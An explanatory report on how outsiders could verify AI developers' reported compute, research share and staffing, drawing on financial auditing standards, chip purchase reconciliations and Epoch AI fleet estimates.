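# Checking AI developers' reported compute and research activity against outside evidence

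## What developers report and what an outsider can check

AI developers run many specialised chips, both to serve finished models to customers and to build the next ones. A developer's total computing (its compute) and the amount that goes to research are useful evidence of how fast its models are likely to improve. Several groups have therefore proposed that developers report both, along with how many people do the research and how much of it AI systems now do. Governments could use these reports to decide when to intervene, and companies could use them to check whether rivals were keeping to an agreement.

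Outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's reports because the developer holds nearly all the records. If a company reports that it ran the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips last year and used 30% of that capacity for research, a reader outside the company cannot inspect the job logs or the data centers to confirm it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its own proposed measures have this problem, since companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate how far they have automated their research for fear of government intervention. The paper recommends that independent third parties corroborate the results.

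Some of the evidence for checking a developer's reported compute already lies outside the company. Developers buy chips from a small number of suppliers, rent capacity from cloud providers that keep their own billing records, and use electricity that someone else meters. Financial auditors have an established method for using such evidence. They estimate a figure from independent data and compare the estimate with the reported figure. None of the laws and commitments described below requires anyone to apply that method to an AI developer's compute.

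### The figures proposed for reporting

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D). Three of them are company-level quantities that an outsider might hope to check.

One measure is researcher headcount: the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team, with some proxy for how their performance varies, such as salaries or individual compute budgets. The count leaves out people who build products on top of existing models, and business, marketing and legal staff. Personnel departments already hold most of this data, and outsiders can piece together some of it from LinkedIn. Interpreting the count is harder, because a shrinking research staff could mean that AI is doing the work or that funding has run out. Chan and colleagues warn that headcount could even rise as long as some step in the research process still needs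 people.

A company could also report its distribution of compute, meaning how much arithmetic went to each stage of training a model, to evaluation, to experiments, to internal inference (running models inside the company, for example as coding or research agents) and to external inference (running finished models for customers). Everything except external inference is research compute. A shift towards internal inference, especially relative to external inference, could mean that AI agents are doing more of the research. Companies probably already track their compute closely because it is so expensive, so the main work would be sorting it into categories. Chan and colleagues rate the figure as highly sensitive, and in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing even the compute used for a model's main training run.

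The third, capital share, is a ratio of costs:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

If a developer spends \$6 billion on research compute, \$1.5 billion on research staff and \$0.5 billion on everything else in R&D, the capital share of its R&D spending is 75%. This share should rise as machines replace people, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. It is not very sensitive to reporting errors. If the developer recorded \$1 billion of that research compute under customer service, its reported research compute would fall by a sixth, but the capital share would fall only to 71%.

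The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, published a longer list in August 2026. It includes a breakdown of compute by task much like the one above, changes over time in R&D staffing and in the use of AI for R&D, and the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. That ratio would be very informative but is probably the hardest item to check, since an experiment draws the same power on the same chips whether a person or an AI system designed it.

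The two proposals differ over who should see the numbers. IFP generally favours publication, but recommends that companies publish this kind of information voluntarily rather than under a legal mandate. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for compute distribution and capital share, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Anyone can check a published figure against outside data, but only someone with permission to see a confidential figure can check it, and an industry aggregate can't be compared with one company's cloud bill.

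### What law and voluntary commitments require

As of December 2026, none of the main instruments requires a developer to report its total compute, the share of it used for research, or the number of its research staff. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it requires figures for individual models.

| Instrument | Status | Compute figures | Research share or headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
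| SB 53 (California) | State law | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State law | None | None |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Training compute and energy, model by model | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | None |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require leading developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", but it can comply with that clause without giving any figures for chips or staff. According to IFP, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated R&D. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would extend reporting on internally used models, but the provisions IFP describes cover risk assessments, incidents and dangerous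 capabilities, not compute totals.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the compute used to train a model and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A checker can test these figures, but they leave out much of a company's research compute, because abandoned projects, small experiments and the daily running of internal research agents are not part of training any one released model.

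The White House accord, the newest of the four, calls for an outside auditor, a term that could easily mislead because the auditor could do the assigned work without checking how many chips a company runs. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the accord on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino's summary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027. The White House described the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", according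 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

It is also unclear how far the audits can be relied on. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may do the audits or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined. Still, if governments later want someone to check compute figures, a firm that already has access to the company and its records would be an obvious candidate.

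### Why accuracy could matter

How accurate a reported figure must be depends on how people use it. If they are tracking a trend, a steady bias does little harm as long as the company uses the same definitions each quarter. A legal limit could require greater accuracy, as the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, shows.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a way to slow the most advanced AI development without shutting companies down. One of its options would require a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve external customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, where the company publishes the results and most of the code. When modelling the effects, the group assumes the remaining 5% goes to capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. All these numbers are tentative, and the group would start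 the safety minimum at about 5% while regulators learned how to administer it.

The rule exists to limit the 5% that goes to capabilities, but nobody would measure that share directly. It is what remains after subtracting the other two figures, so it is very sensitive to errors in them. If a company reports 70% external inference when the truth is 65%, and the difference goes to capabilities, then capabilities compute is 10% of the total, twice the reported share, even though the company has overstated its external inference by less than 8%.

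An error in the total does even more damage. A developer with a million chips might report only 900,000 and divide those exactly as the rule requires, with 630,000 for customers, 225,000 for safety research and 45,000 for capabilities. If it also used the 100,000 unreported chips for capabilities, it would be using 145,000 chips for that work, more than three times the number it reported. An auditor who checked only the percentages would still pass the report, because they are correct for the reported fleet.

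The AI Futures Project would rely on auditors with extensive access inside the company. It thinks interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough. Outside evidence would be most useful for checking whether the company has shown auditors its whole fleet, because that is where inside access is weakest.

### Units, with a worked example

Reports and outside evidence rarely come in the same unit. Chip suppliers count chips, utilities measure power, and laws and research papers usually give compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual arithmetic operations that a chip performs. FLOP measures the total work done, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

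Analysts compare data centers that use different chips by converting each site's chips into Nvidia H100-equivalents (H100e), based on their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 100,000 H100e, and so does one with 40,000 newer chips rated at two and a half times the H100's speed. An H100's 8-bit rating is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so each site's total is about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second.

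Chips run real workloads well below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the site performs $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, or roughly $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP over 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds).

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power, the site's IT power, meaning the power used by computing equipment, is 140 megawatts. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power. With a PUE of 1.2, the site draws 168 megawatts, including cooling and other building loads.

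A checker can do the same calculation in reverse, estimating 100,000 chips from a meter reading of 168 megawatts. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumptions. With a PUE of 1.3 instead of 1.2, the same reading implies about 92,000 chips. The chip count alone also doesn't show how much work the chips did, which depends on utilisation.

### Four ways for a figure to be wrong

Financial auditors distinguish errors of completeness, accuracy, classification and cut-off. All four apply to reported compute, and distinguishing them is useful because evidence that exposes one may not help detect another.

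A developer's report can leave out compute, such as chips rented through an affiliate or a site that opened too recently to be in the internal database. In other cases, honest people could disagree about whose compute it is. The AI Futures Project worries that a developer could have another company run the developer's models to generate training data, then take back the filtered results. The developer would benefit from the research, but the chips would be counted as the other company's. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data at all.

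A report is inaccurate if it gives the wrong quantity for compute it includes. One likely cause is confusion over units. The H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers have often used for training, is half its 8-bit rating, so a training run that reaches 40% of the 16-bit speed reaches only 20% of the 8-bit speed. An analyst who multiplies the 40% by the 8-bit rating gets double the correct figure. Another likely cause is a wrong assumption about utilisation. If the site in the example ran at 40% instead of the assumed 30%, its monthly total was about $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a third higher with the same number of chips.

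Misclassification puts compute in the wrong category without changing the total. For example, a company's own coding agents may run on the same servers as customer traffic and be counted as external inference. Some misclassification is unavoidable. Chan and colleagues expect companies with different workflows to categorise the same activity differently. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so its proposal has auditors check that safety work is published instead of judging its purpose. Chip counts and power readings will still match a misclassified report, so detecting a false research share, if it is possible, is a separate and harder problem than checking the total.

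Cut-off errors assign compute to the wrong period. If a developer has 100,000 chips on December 31 but 40,000 of them arrived on October 1, its average fleet over the year was about 70,000, and a report that multiplies the year-end count by twelve months overstates capacity by more than 40%. Developers can also use timing to get around a rule without reporting anything false. If a rule required a company to use an annual average of at least 70% of its compute to serve customers, a company with a constant fleet could comply by using 55% for six months and 85% for the next six, and do much more research in the first half of the year. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness in an outright pause, since companies might generate training data early and store it for use once the pause ends.

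## How auditors test a figure against an independent expectation

A financial auditor has two main ways to test a figure. In a test of details, the auditor picks individual transactions and compares them with invoices, contracts or bank records. In an analytical procedure, the auditor uses other data to work out what the total should be and compares that expectation with the company's figure. An outsider who can't see a developer's job logs would have to rely mostly on analytical procedures.

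Audits of US public companies follow *AS 2305*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that Congress set up to oversee those audits. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 520, or a national version that conforms to it, such as the New Zealand External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 520* (2011). Both standards describe much the same procedure. The auditor chooses a relationship that should predict the figure, checks the data, forms an expectation and decides how large a difference to accept. After these steps, the auditor compares the expectation with the reported figure and investigates if the difference is larger than the accepted amount.

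### Choosing a relationship and checking the data

An auditor can check the rent a landlord reports from office buildings by predicting it from the floor area, the rent per square metre and the share of the space that tenants occupy. The international auditing standard ISA 520 has a similar example with apartments. According to the text published by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), such a prediction can be persuasive enough to replace tests of details if the auditor verifies the inputs. Predicting revenue from profit margins gives weaker evidence, which is mainly useful in support of other tests.

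Relationships between figures are less predictable when a business is changing or when managers can freely choose the amounts. Both problems apply to AI developers. If a developer's chip fleet doubles in a year, last year's compute total is a poor guide to this year's. Managers largely decide what share of compute goes to research, and ISA 520 gives research spending as an example of an expense that is harder to predict than a profit margin. The relationship between chips and electricity is much more predictable, because a chip has to draw power to run.

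The auditor also has to judge the data behind the expectation. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor considers whether the data came from outside the company and, if not, whether the people who produced it were independent of those responsible for the figure being tested. Data is also more reliable if it comes from a well-controlled system or if someone has already audited it, and an expectation is stronger if it draws on several sources. The landlord's auditor might take floor areas from a surveyor's plans, rents from signed leases and occupancy from site visits. If the only source for occupancy is the landlord's spreadsheet, the auditor has to test the spreadsheet before relying on it.

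### Setting a threshold before comparing

The landlord's average rent is \$300 per square metre a year and average occupancy is 90%, so the expected income is:

$$40{,}000 \times \$300 \times 0.90 = \$10.8 \text{ million}$$

While planning the test, the auditor decides how large a difference to accept without looking for an explanation. This investigation threshold depends mainly on materiality, meaning how large an error would have to be to matter to people who use the accounts. It should be smaller when the risk of misstatement is higher. Setting it in advance makes it harder to excuse an awkward difference afterwards. With a threshold of 5% of the expectation, the auditor would accept a difference of up to \$540,000. The landlord's reported income is \$250,000, or 2.3%, below the expectation, so the auditor accepts it without further investigation.

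A 5% threshold for reported compute might be small enough to track a trend, but it would be far too large to enforce the AI Futures Project's proposed limit on capabilities research.

A small threshold is useful only if the expectation is precise. If an honest report can easily differ from the expectation by 10%, a 5% threshold will cause many false alarms, while a 20% threshold will let large errors through. The PCAOB (2024) said its staff had seen this problem in ordinary audits, where auditors used expectations too imprecise to reveal a difference from the company's figure.

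### Splitting the figure by site and month

Auditors can often make an expectation more precise by using more detailed data. The PCAOB standard advises that monthly amounts generally work better than annual ones, and that comparisons by location usually work better than company-wide ones. The landlord's rent passed the company-wide test, but a comparison of individual buildings gives a different result:

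| Building | Rent per m² | Occupancy | Expected income | Reported income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | \$400 | 95% | \$3.80m | \$3.83m | +0.8% |
| B | \$320 | 90% | \$2.88m | \$2.90m | +0.7% |
| C | \$280 | 90% | \$2.52m | \$2.10m | −16.7% |
| D | \$200 | 85% | \$1.70m | \$1.72m | +1.2% |
| All four | | | \$10.90m | \$10.55m | −3.2% |

Building C's income is \$420,000 below the expected figure. The company-wide test showed a gap of only \$250,000, and it would have accepted even the full \$420,000. Slightly higher income from the other buildings offset \$70,000 of the shortfall. Using averages hid another \$100,000 by making the company-wide expectation too low, because the most expensive building was also the fullest. A 5% threshold for Building C alone is \$126,000, less than a third of its shortfall.

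Monthly data could narrow the search further. Building C should bring in \$210,000 a month. If the accounts show that amount for ten months and nothing for November and December, the auditor knows which entries to ask about.

Splitting the data helps most when an error is concentrated in one place. If the landlord understated the income from every building by 4.9%, each building would pass a 5% test even though more than \$500,000 was missing in total. Auditors therefore have to consider whether small misstatements could add up to an unacceptable one. More detail also helps little if every expectation contains the same mistake. If a checker uses electricity data from 20 data centers to test a developer's reported fleet but assumes the wrong power draw per chip, all 20 expectations will be wrong in the same direction, so they are not independent checks.

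### Investigating a difference

An auditor who finds a large difference usually starts by asking management about it, but must check the answer against other evidence. The landlord might say that tenants in Building C had two rent-free months during repairs. The auditor could look for repair bills and signed lease changes, or write to the tenants directly, which auditors call external confirmation. The auditor should also reconsider the expectation, which may be wrong. If the evidence doesn't support any explanation, the auditor has to use other tests to find out whether the figure is misstated, and should treat the unexplained difference as a possible sign of a higher risk of misstatement.

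This step would be difficult for someone checking an AI developer from outside. A developer might explain a 15% gap between its reported FLOP and the expected figure by saying that its chips sat idle more than usual. That could well be true, but the best evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Without access to them, a checker could find the gap but not tell whether the report was false.

### The PCAOB's 2024 proposal

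An auditor can't test a figure against an expectation derived from that same figure. If the landlord's auditor divided reported income by floor area to get an average rent, then multiplied that average by the floor area, the result would match the reported income even if that income were wrong. Estimates of an AI developer's compute have the same flaw if they trace back to the developer's own announcements.

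In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed a replacement for AS 2305 that would have explicitly barred auditors from building an expectation from the company's own amount, or from information based on it. The PCAOB called this practice "circular auditing". The current standard does not explicitly bar it, although it describes the procedure as a comparison with data from other sources.

The Center for Audit Quality (2024), which represents auditors of US public companies, supported the rule's aim but worried that auditors might read it as a ban on using any company data. It argued that auditors should be allowed to use a related company figure if they have tested it and it does not derive from the figure under test. For example, an auditor could predict interest costs from a debt balance that the lender has confirmed, or payroll from this year's headcount and last year's audited cost per employee. This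 seems right, but related figures can share an omission. A checker who predicts a developer's total compute from its list of data centers could verify every site on the list and still miss one that the developer left out of both the list and the total.

The proposal would also have capped the investigation threshold at tolerable misstatement, roughly the largest error an auditor can accept in a single account. The Center for Audit Quality objected that a higher threshold can be reasonable when the auditor also runs other tests or checks many parts of an account separately.

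The PCAOB has not adopted the proposal and appears to have dropped it. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* reported that the board's new leaders had "all but cleared the deck" of pending rule-writing projects. As of November 2026, the proposal was not on the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. AS 2305, which has changed little since 1989, therefore remains in force.

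Some similar ideas may still become part of the international standard. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 520, published a draft revision. According to the Australian standard-setter's summary (AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026), the draft would cap the threshold at performance materiality, an amount auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they don't find. Auditors would have to investigate any larger difference to determine whether it was a misstatement. The consultation closes on December 15, 2026, and the IAASB (2026) aims to finish the standard in the last quarter of 2027. Auditors would start using it about 18 months later.

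### Whether better data could replace tests of details

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should include tests of details when responding to a significant risk, such as fraud, rather than rely on analytical procedures alone. One reason is that managers may be able to override controls and adjust the company's records so that the usual relationships still seem to hold. For example, a landlord who hides rent might also report lower occupancy to match.

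The Center for Audit Quality argues that this restriction may soon become outdated because, with reliable and sufficiently detailed data, an analytical procedure could be about as precise as a test of details. For example, predicting each tenant's rent for each month would not be very different from checking the leases one by one. The group asks the PCAOB to keep the restriction under review. Its argument calls for some caution because its members would benefit from more freedom to choose their methods. Neither the PCAOB's 2024 proposal nor the IAASB's 2026 draft would lift the restriction.

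A developer's managers could falsify hourly logs as well as an annual total, though it might take more work. Detailed data is much stronger evidence when the company does not control it, as with hourly readings from a utility's own meters. Even then, a developer with a strong reason to hide compute would present what auditors call a significant risk. Under auditors' current rules, a checker would need to trace some individual items, such as chip deliveries, in addition to estimating the total.

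### Testing for missing items

Auditors test for overstatement and understatement in opposite directions. To check whether a company has overstated its assets, an auditor can pick entries from its books and look for proof that the assets exist. This method can't find assets left out of the books. To find those, the auditor has to start with records outside the accounts, such as shipping documents, and check that each item appears in the books.

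Analytical procedures can also help auditors detect omissions. The PCAOB standard gives the example of predicting a company's sales from its production statistics or the square footage of its shops. If reported sales are far below the prediction, some sales may be missing from the accounts, even if the auditor can't yet identify any of them.

In the earlier example of a developer that reports only 900,000 of its million chips, a checker could inspect every reported chip and find nothing wrong. Suppose instead that the checker has suppliers' delivery records for the whole fleet, that all deliveries are the same size, and that the developer has left a tenth of them out of its register. If the checker picks 30 deliveries at random and looks for each in the register, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

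$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

This only works if the outside records are complete. If the developer rented the hidden chips through an affiliate, the chips might not appear in any supplier's list of deliveries to the developer.

### How well these tests find errors and fraud

Some evidence suggests that comparing accounts with physical or operational data can help detect fraud. *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk* (Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman, 2009) compared growth in financial results such as revenue with growth in public nonfinancial figures such as a company's number of shops, warehouse space and headcount. If a retailer reports 30% revenue growth while its floor space grows by 5%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The study found that the gap was significantly larger at companies that had committed fraud than at competitors that had not.

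One explanation, which Brazel gave the Journal of Accountancy, is that people who manipulate revenue or expenses to increase profits "don't cover their tracks with the nonfinancial measures". In a 2012 follow-up article, Brazel and colleagues add that companies may find it especially hard to falsify measures that an independent party produces. This is a reason to prefer utility and supplier records to records the developer compiles.

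This research is encouraging for compute checks, but the situations differ. A company that inflates its revenue has too few shops or staff for the sales it reports, while a developer that hides compute would have more chips, or use more electricity, than its reported compute would require. The companies in the study may also not have expected anyone to make the comparison, whereas a developer that knew a regulator would check its electricity use every quarter would have a reason to prepare.

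A large gap is also far from proof of fraud. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 reports are false, and a test flags 60% of the false reports and 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 12 false reports and 98 honest ones, so only about one flagged report in nine will be false. These rates are illustrative, but whenever false reports are rare, auditors will spend most of their effort investigating honest companies.

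To measure how many errors a test misses, some researchers, including Kinney and also Wheeler and Pany, have planted errors of a known size in accounts and counted how many the procedures flagged. Studies of known frauds can't measure this because they leave out the frauds that were never discovered. A calculation shows what a planted-error study can measure. Suppose four equal buildings should each bring in \$2.7 million, and honest figures vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of 3%, or \$81,000 per building. If the variations are normally distributed and independent, the standard deviation for all four together is \$162,000. The auditor investigates any shortfall of more than two standard deviations.

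If someone removes \$250,000 of income from one building, the company-wide test flags the shortfall 32% of the time, while a test of that building flags it 86% of the time. But testing the four buildings separately causes more false alarms. When nothing is wrong, at least one of the four tests gives a false alarm about 9% of the time, compared with about 2% for the company-wide test.

The choice of benchmark can matter too. A later study by Brazel and others, described in an NC State University press release, found that some companies committed fraud to keep their reported revenue high when revenue fell across their industry. An auditor who compared such a company only with its own past might see nothing unusual, but industry data would make the steady revenue look suspicious. Similarly, if a developer reports flat compute while all its rivals are expanding quickly, the report may be true,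 but it deserves a closer look.

Even a good test will fail if the auditor ignores the result. Brazel, Jones and Prawitt (2014), in *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures*, found that a high risk of fraud did not by itself make auditors pay more attention to nonfinancial data that conflicted with the financial figures. They did react appropriately when effectively prompted, and the prompt had a stronger effect when they had assessed the fraud risk as high. Rules for checking reported compute should therefore probably require a comparison with outside evidence and set in advance how large a discrepancy calls for investigation, instead of relying on a suspicious checker to think of making the comparison.

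## Working from chip purchases to the size of the fleet

For a developer that owns its chips, purchase records are probably the most direct outside evidence of its total compute. A checker can turn them into an expectation with a reconciliation, an accounting test in which the fleet at the end of a period must follow from the fleet at the start:

$$\text{closing chips} = \text{opening chips} + \text{purchases} - \text{retirements} - \text{resales}$$

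Suppose a developer had 400,000 chips on January 1, then bought 250,000, scrapped 30,000 and sold 20,000 during the year. It should have 600,000 on December 31. If it reports 540,000, it has to account for the other 60,000, which might be in storage or running at a site it didn't report.

Each term needs its own evidence, preferably from someone other than the developer. The asset register in the table is the company's own list of its equipment.

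| Term | Supporting records | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Opening chips | Last period's asset register, ideally already checked | Occasional company statements |
| Purchases | Sellers' invoices, shipping documents, customs records | Sellers' revenue and buyers' capital spending, as totals |
| Retirements | Asset register, recyclers' receipts | Almost nothing |
| Resales | Sales contracts, the new owner's records | Almost nothing |
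| Closing chips | Asset register, serial numbers read on site | Occasional company statements |

The most useful records are private. For example, US exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, but the government does not publish the filings (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

Retirements are hard to see, but they matter little while fleets are growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales and ownership, thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. By its estimates, Google owned about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. If Google had retired a tenth of its 2024 fleet unnoticed, the 2025 estimate would be off by less than 3%. Retirements would matter much more if a legal limit stopped fleets from growing. A company that replaced a quarter of its chips each year could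 then hide a lot of compute by reporting old chips as scrapped and continuing to run them.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, discloses enough for an outsider to try to reconcile its chip purchases with the size of its fleet. It reported 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. For 2025 it gave only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted that increase into about 247,000 chips, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of chip draws. Adding these to the 2024 total gave about 497,000 installed chips. Including chips CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, the estimate was 520,000, with a 90% range of 507,000 to 534,000.

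The range of less than 3% either way assumes that CoreWeave's own disclosures are correct, so it would be of little use for testing them. Epoch AI's comparison with revenue is a better test. If customers rented the chips 80% of the time at the assumed prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about \$4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was \$5.1 billion.

### From sellers' revenue to chips sold

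Chip sellers rarely publish how many chips they have sold, so Epoch AI usually divides revenue by price. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it between types of chip using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an average price from press and analyst reports. The price is a large source of error. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or its close successor, the H200, at \$25,000 to \$32,000 in 2024, so \$25 billion of revenue could represent about 780,000 to a million chips.

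Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to test this method. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. Since a Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate of total compute was about 7% too low. That is a good result for an outside estimate, but the Hopper comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI had adjusted its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's figures.

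For Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centers, Epoch AI used a different method, and its first estimate was much further off. In early January 2026 it estimated that 2.5 million existed, based on the size of two large sites and guesses about their share of the total. A month later Amazon said it had "1.4 million chips landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure, or roughly 0.9 million H100e. "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure seems to describe early February rather than the end of 2025.

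Custom chips like these are difficult to count because they have no open market and so no market price. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom, whose revenue suggests that Google spent roughly \$12 billion on them in 2025. To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what each chip costs to make and then adds Broadcom's profit margin:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{manufacturing cost}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

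A chip that costs \$1,000 to make sells for \$2,000 at a 50% margin and almost \$2,900 at a 65% margin. Outside estimates of the price of one recent TPU range from \$8,000 to \$13,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy over 60% more chips than at the higher one.

### From chips sold to owners

The next step is to work out who bought the chips, and sellers' public filings help only a little. In the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual 10-K report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia disclosed that two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue. It did not name them, and direct customers include distributors and server makers that sell the chips on. Even Nvidia has to estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

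In the same filing, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which uses the same phrase to describe itself. The remark suggests that Nvidia can trace some demand to a company that owns almost none of the chips it uses. But "meaningful" could cover a wide range of amounts, so a checker couldn't derive an expected figure from it. Huang was no more precise in Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2026, when he said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout".

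Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales between owners by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest cloud and internet customers make up about half of its data center revenue. It uses analysts' estimates to split that half, then checks the split against each buyer's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

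The adjustment is reasonable but relies on judgement, and the error ranges are wide. Epoch AI's central estimate of Meta's Nvidia fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.84 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.42 to 2.37 million. The errors for different owners are also related. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated every large buyer's fleet.

### From purchased chips to running chips

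Sellers usually record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Before the chips can do any work, they may still need to be put into servers, shipped to a data center and installed once power and cooling are available. CoreWeave once reported a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. New products can take longer. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months.

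Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters and acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. It applied this assumption to Google in September 2026:

| Google, end of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million |
| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million |
| All chips owned (H100e) | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
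| Share in operation | 0.69 | 0.55–0.88 |
| Chips running (H100e) | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |

Multiplying the estimated 4.98 million chips Google owns by 0.69 gives about 3.4 million running. The central estimates come from a simulation, so they don't add or multiply exactly. Google divides the running chips between its cloud customers, its own products and its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

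An operational share of 0.69 may seem low for a lag of only a few months. The reason is that Google's fleet was growing so fast. If the chips running today are those the company owned a time $L$ ago, and the fleet grows by a factor $g$ each year, then:

$$\text{operational share} = g^{-L}$$

Google's fleet grew by a factor of about 3.7 in 2025. With steady growth, a lag of one quarter leaves about 72% of the fleet running ($3.7^{-0.25} \approx 0.72$), while a lag of half a quarter leaves 85% and a lag of two quarters leaves 52%. These shares are close to Epoch AI's figures. If the fleet had grown by only 20%, a one-quarter lag would have left 96% of it running.

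Using a single lag for every chip causes a further error. Suppose the total number of chips purchased grows from 1 million to 4 million in a year, and two-thirds of chips wait a year for installation while the rest start at once. The average lag is eight months, which would suggest about 1.6 million running chips. The true number is 2 million, because the third that start at once include many recent purchases.

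The lag between buying chips and installing them is the larger source of uncertainty in the Google estimate. The estimate of chips owned ranges from 15% below the central figure to 17% above it, while the estimate of chips running ranges from 23% below to 33% above. A checker using this estimate would have little reason to object if Google reported either 3 million or 4 million running H100e. Rules requiring developers to report owned and running chips separately could reduce this problem. The checker could then compare the owned figure with purchases and ask where the uninstalled chips were.

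### Where purchase records fall short

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so almost none of it appears in purchase records under their names. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Chips can also change users without moving. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and no chip seller would have had a sale to record. Developers' technical documentation rarely supplies the missing information. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how its training divides between chip suppliers.

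Chips can also change hands after the first sale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The width of that range shows how poorly outsiders can track resales. Epoch AI also cites an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. If a company resold its chips, purchase records would overstate its fleet and understate the buyer's. The second error is more worrying for a regulator looking for hidden compute.

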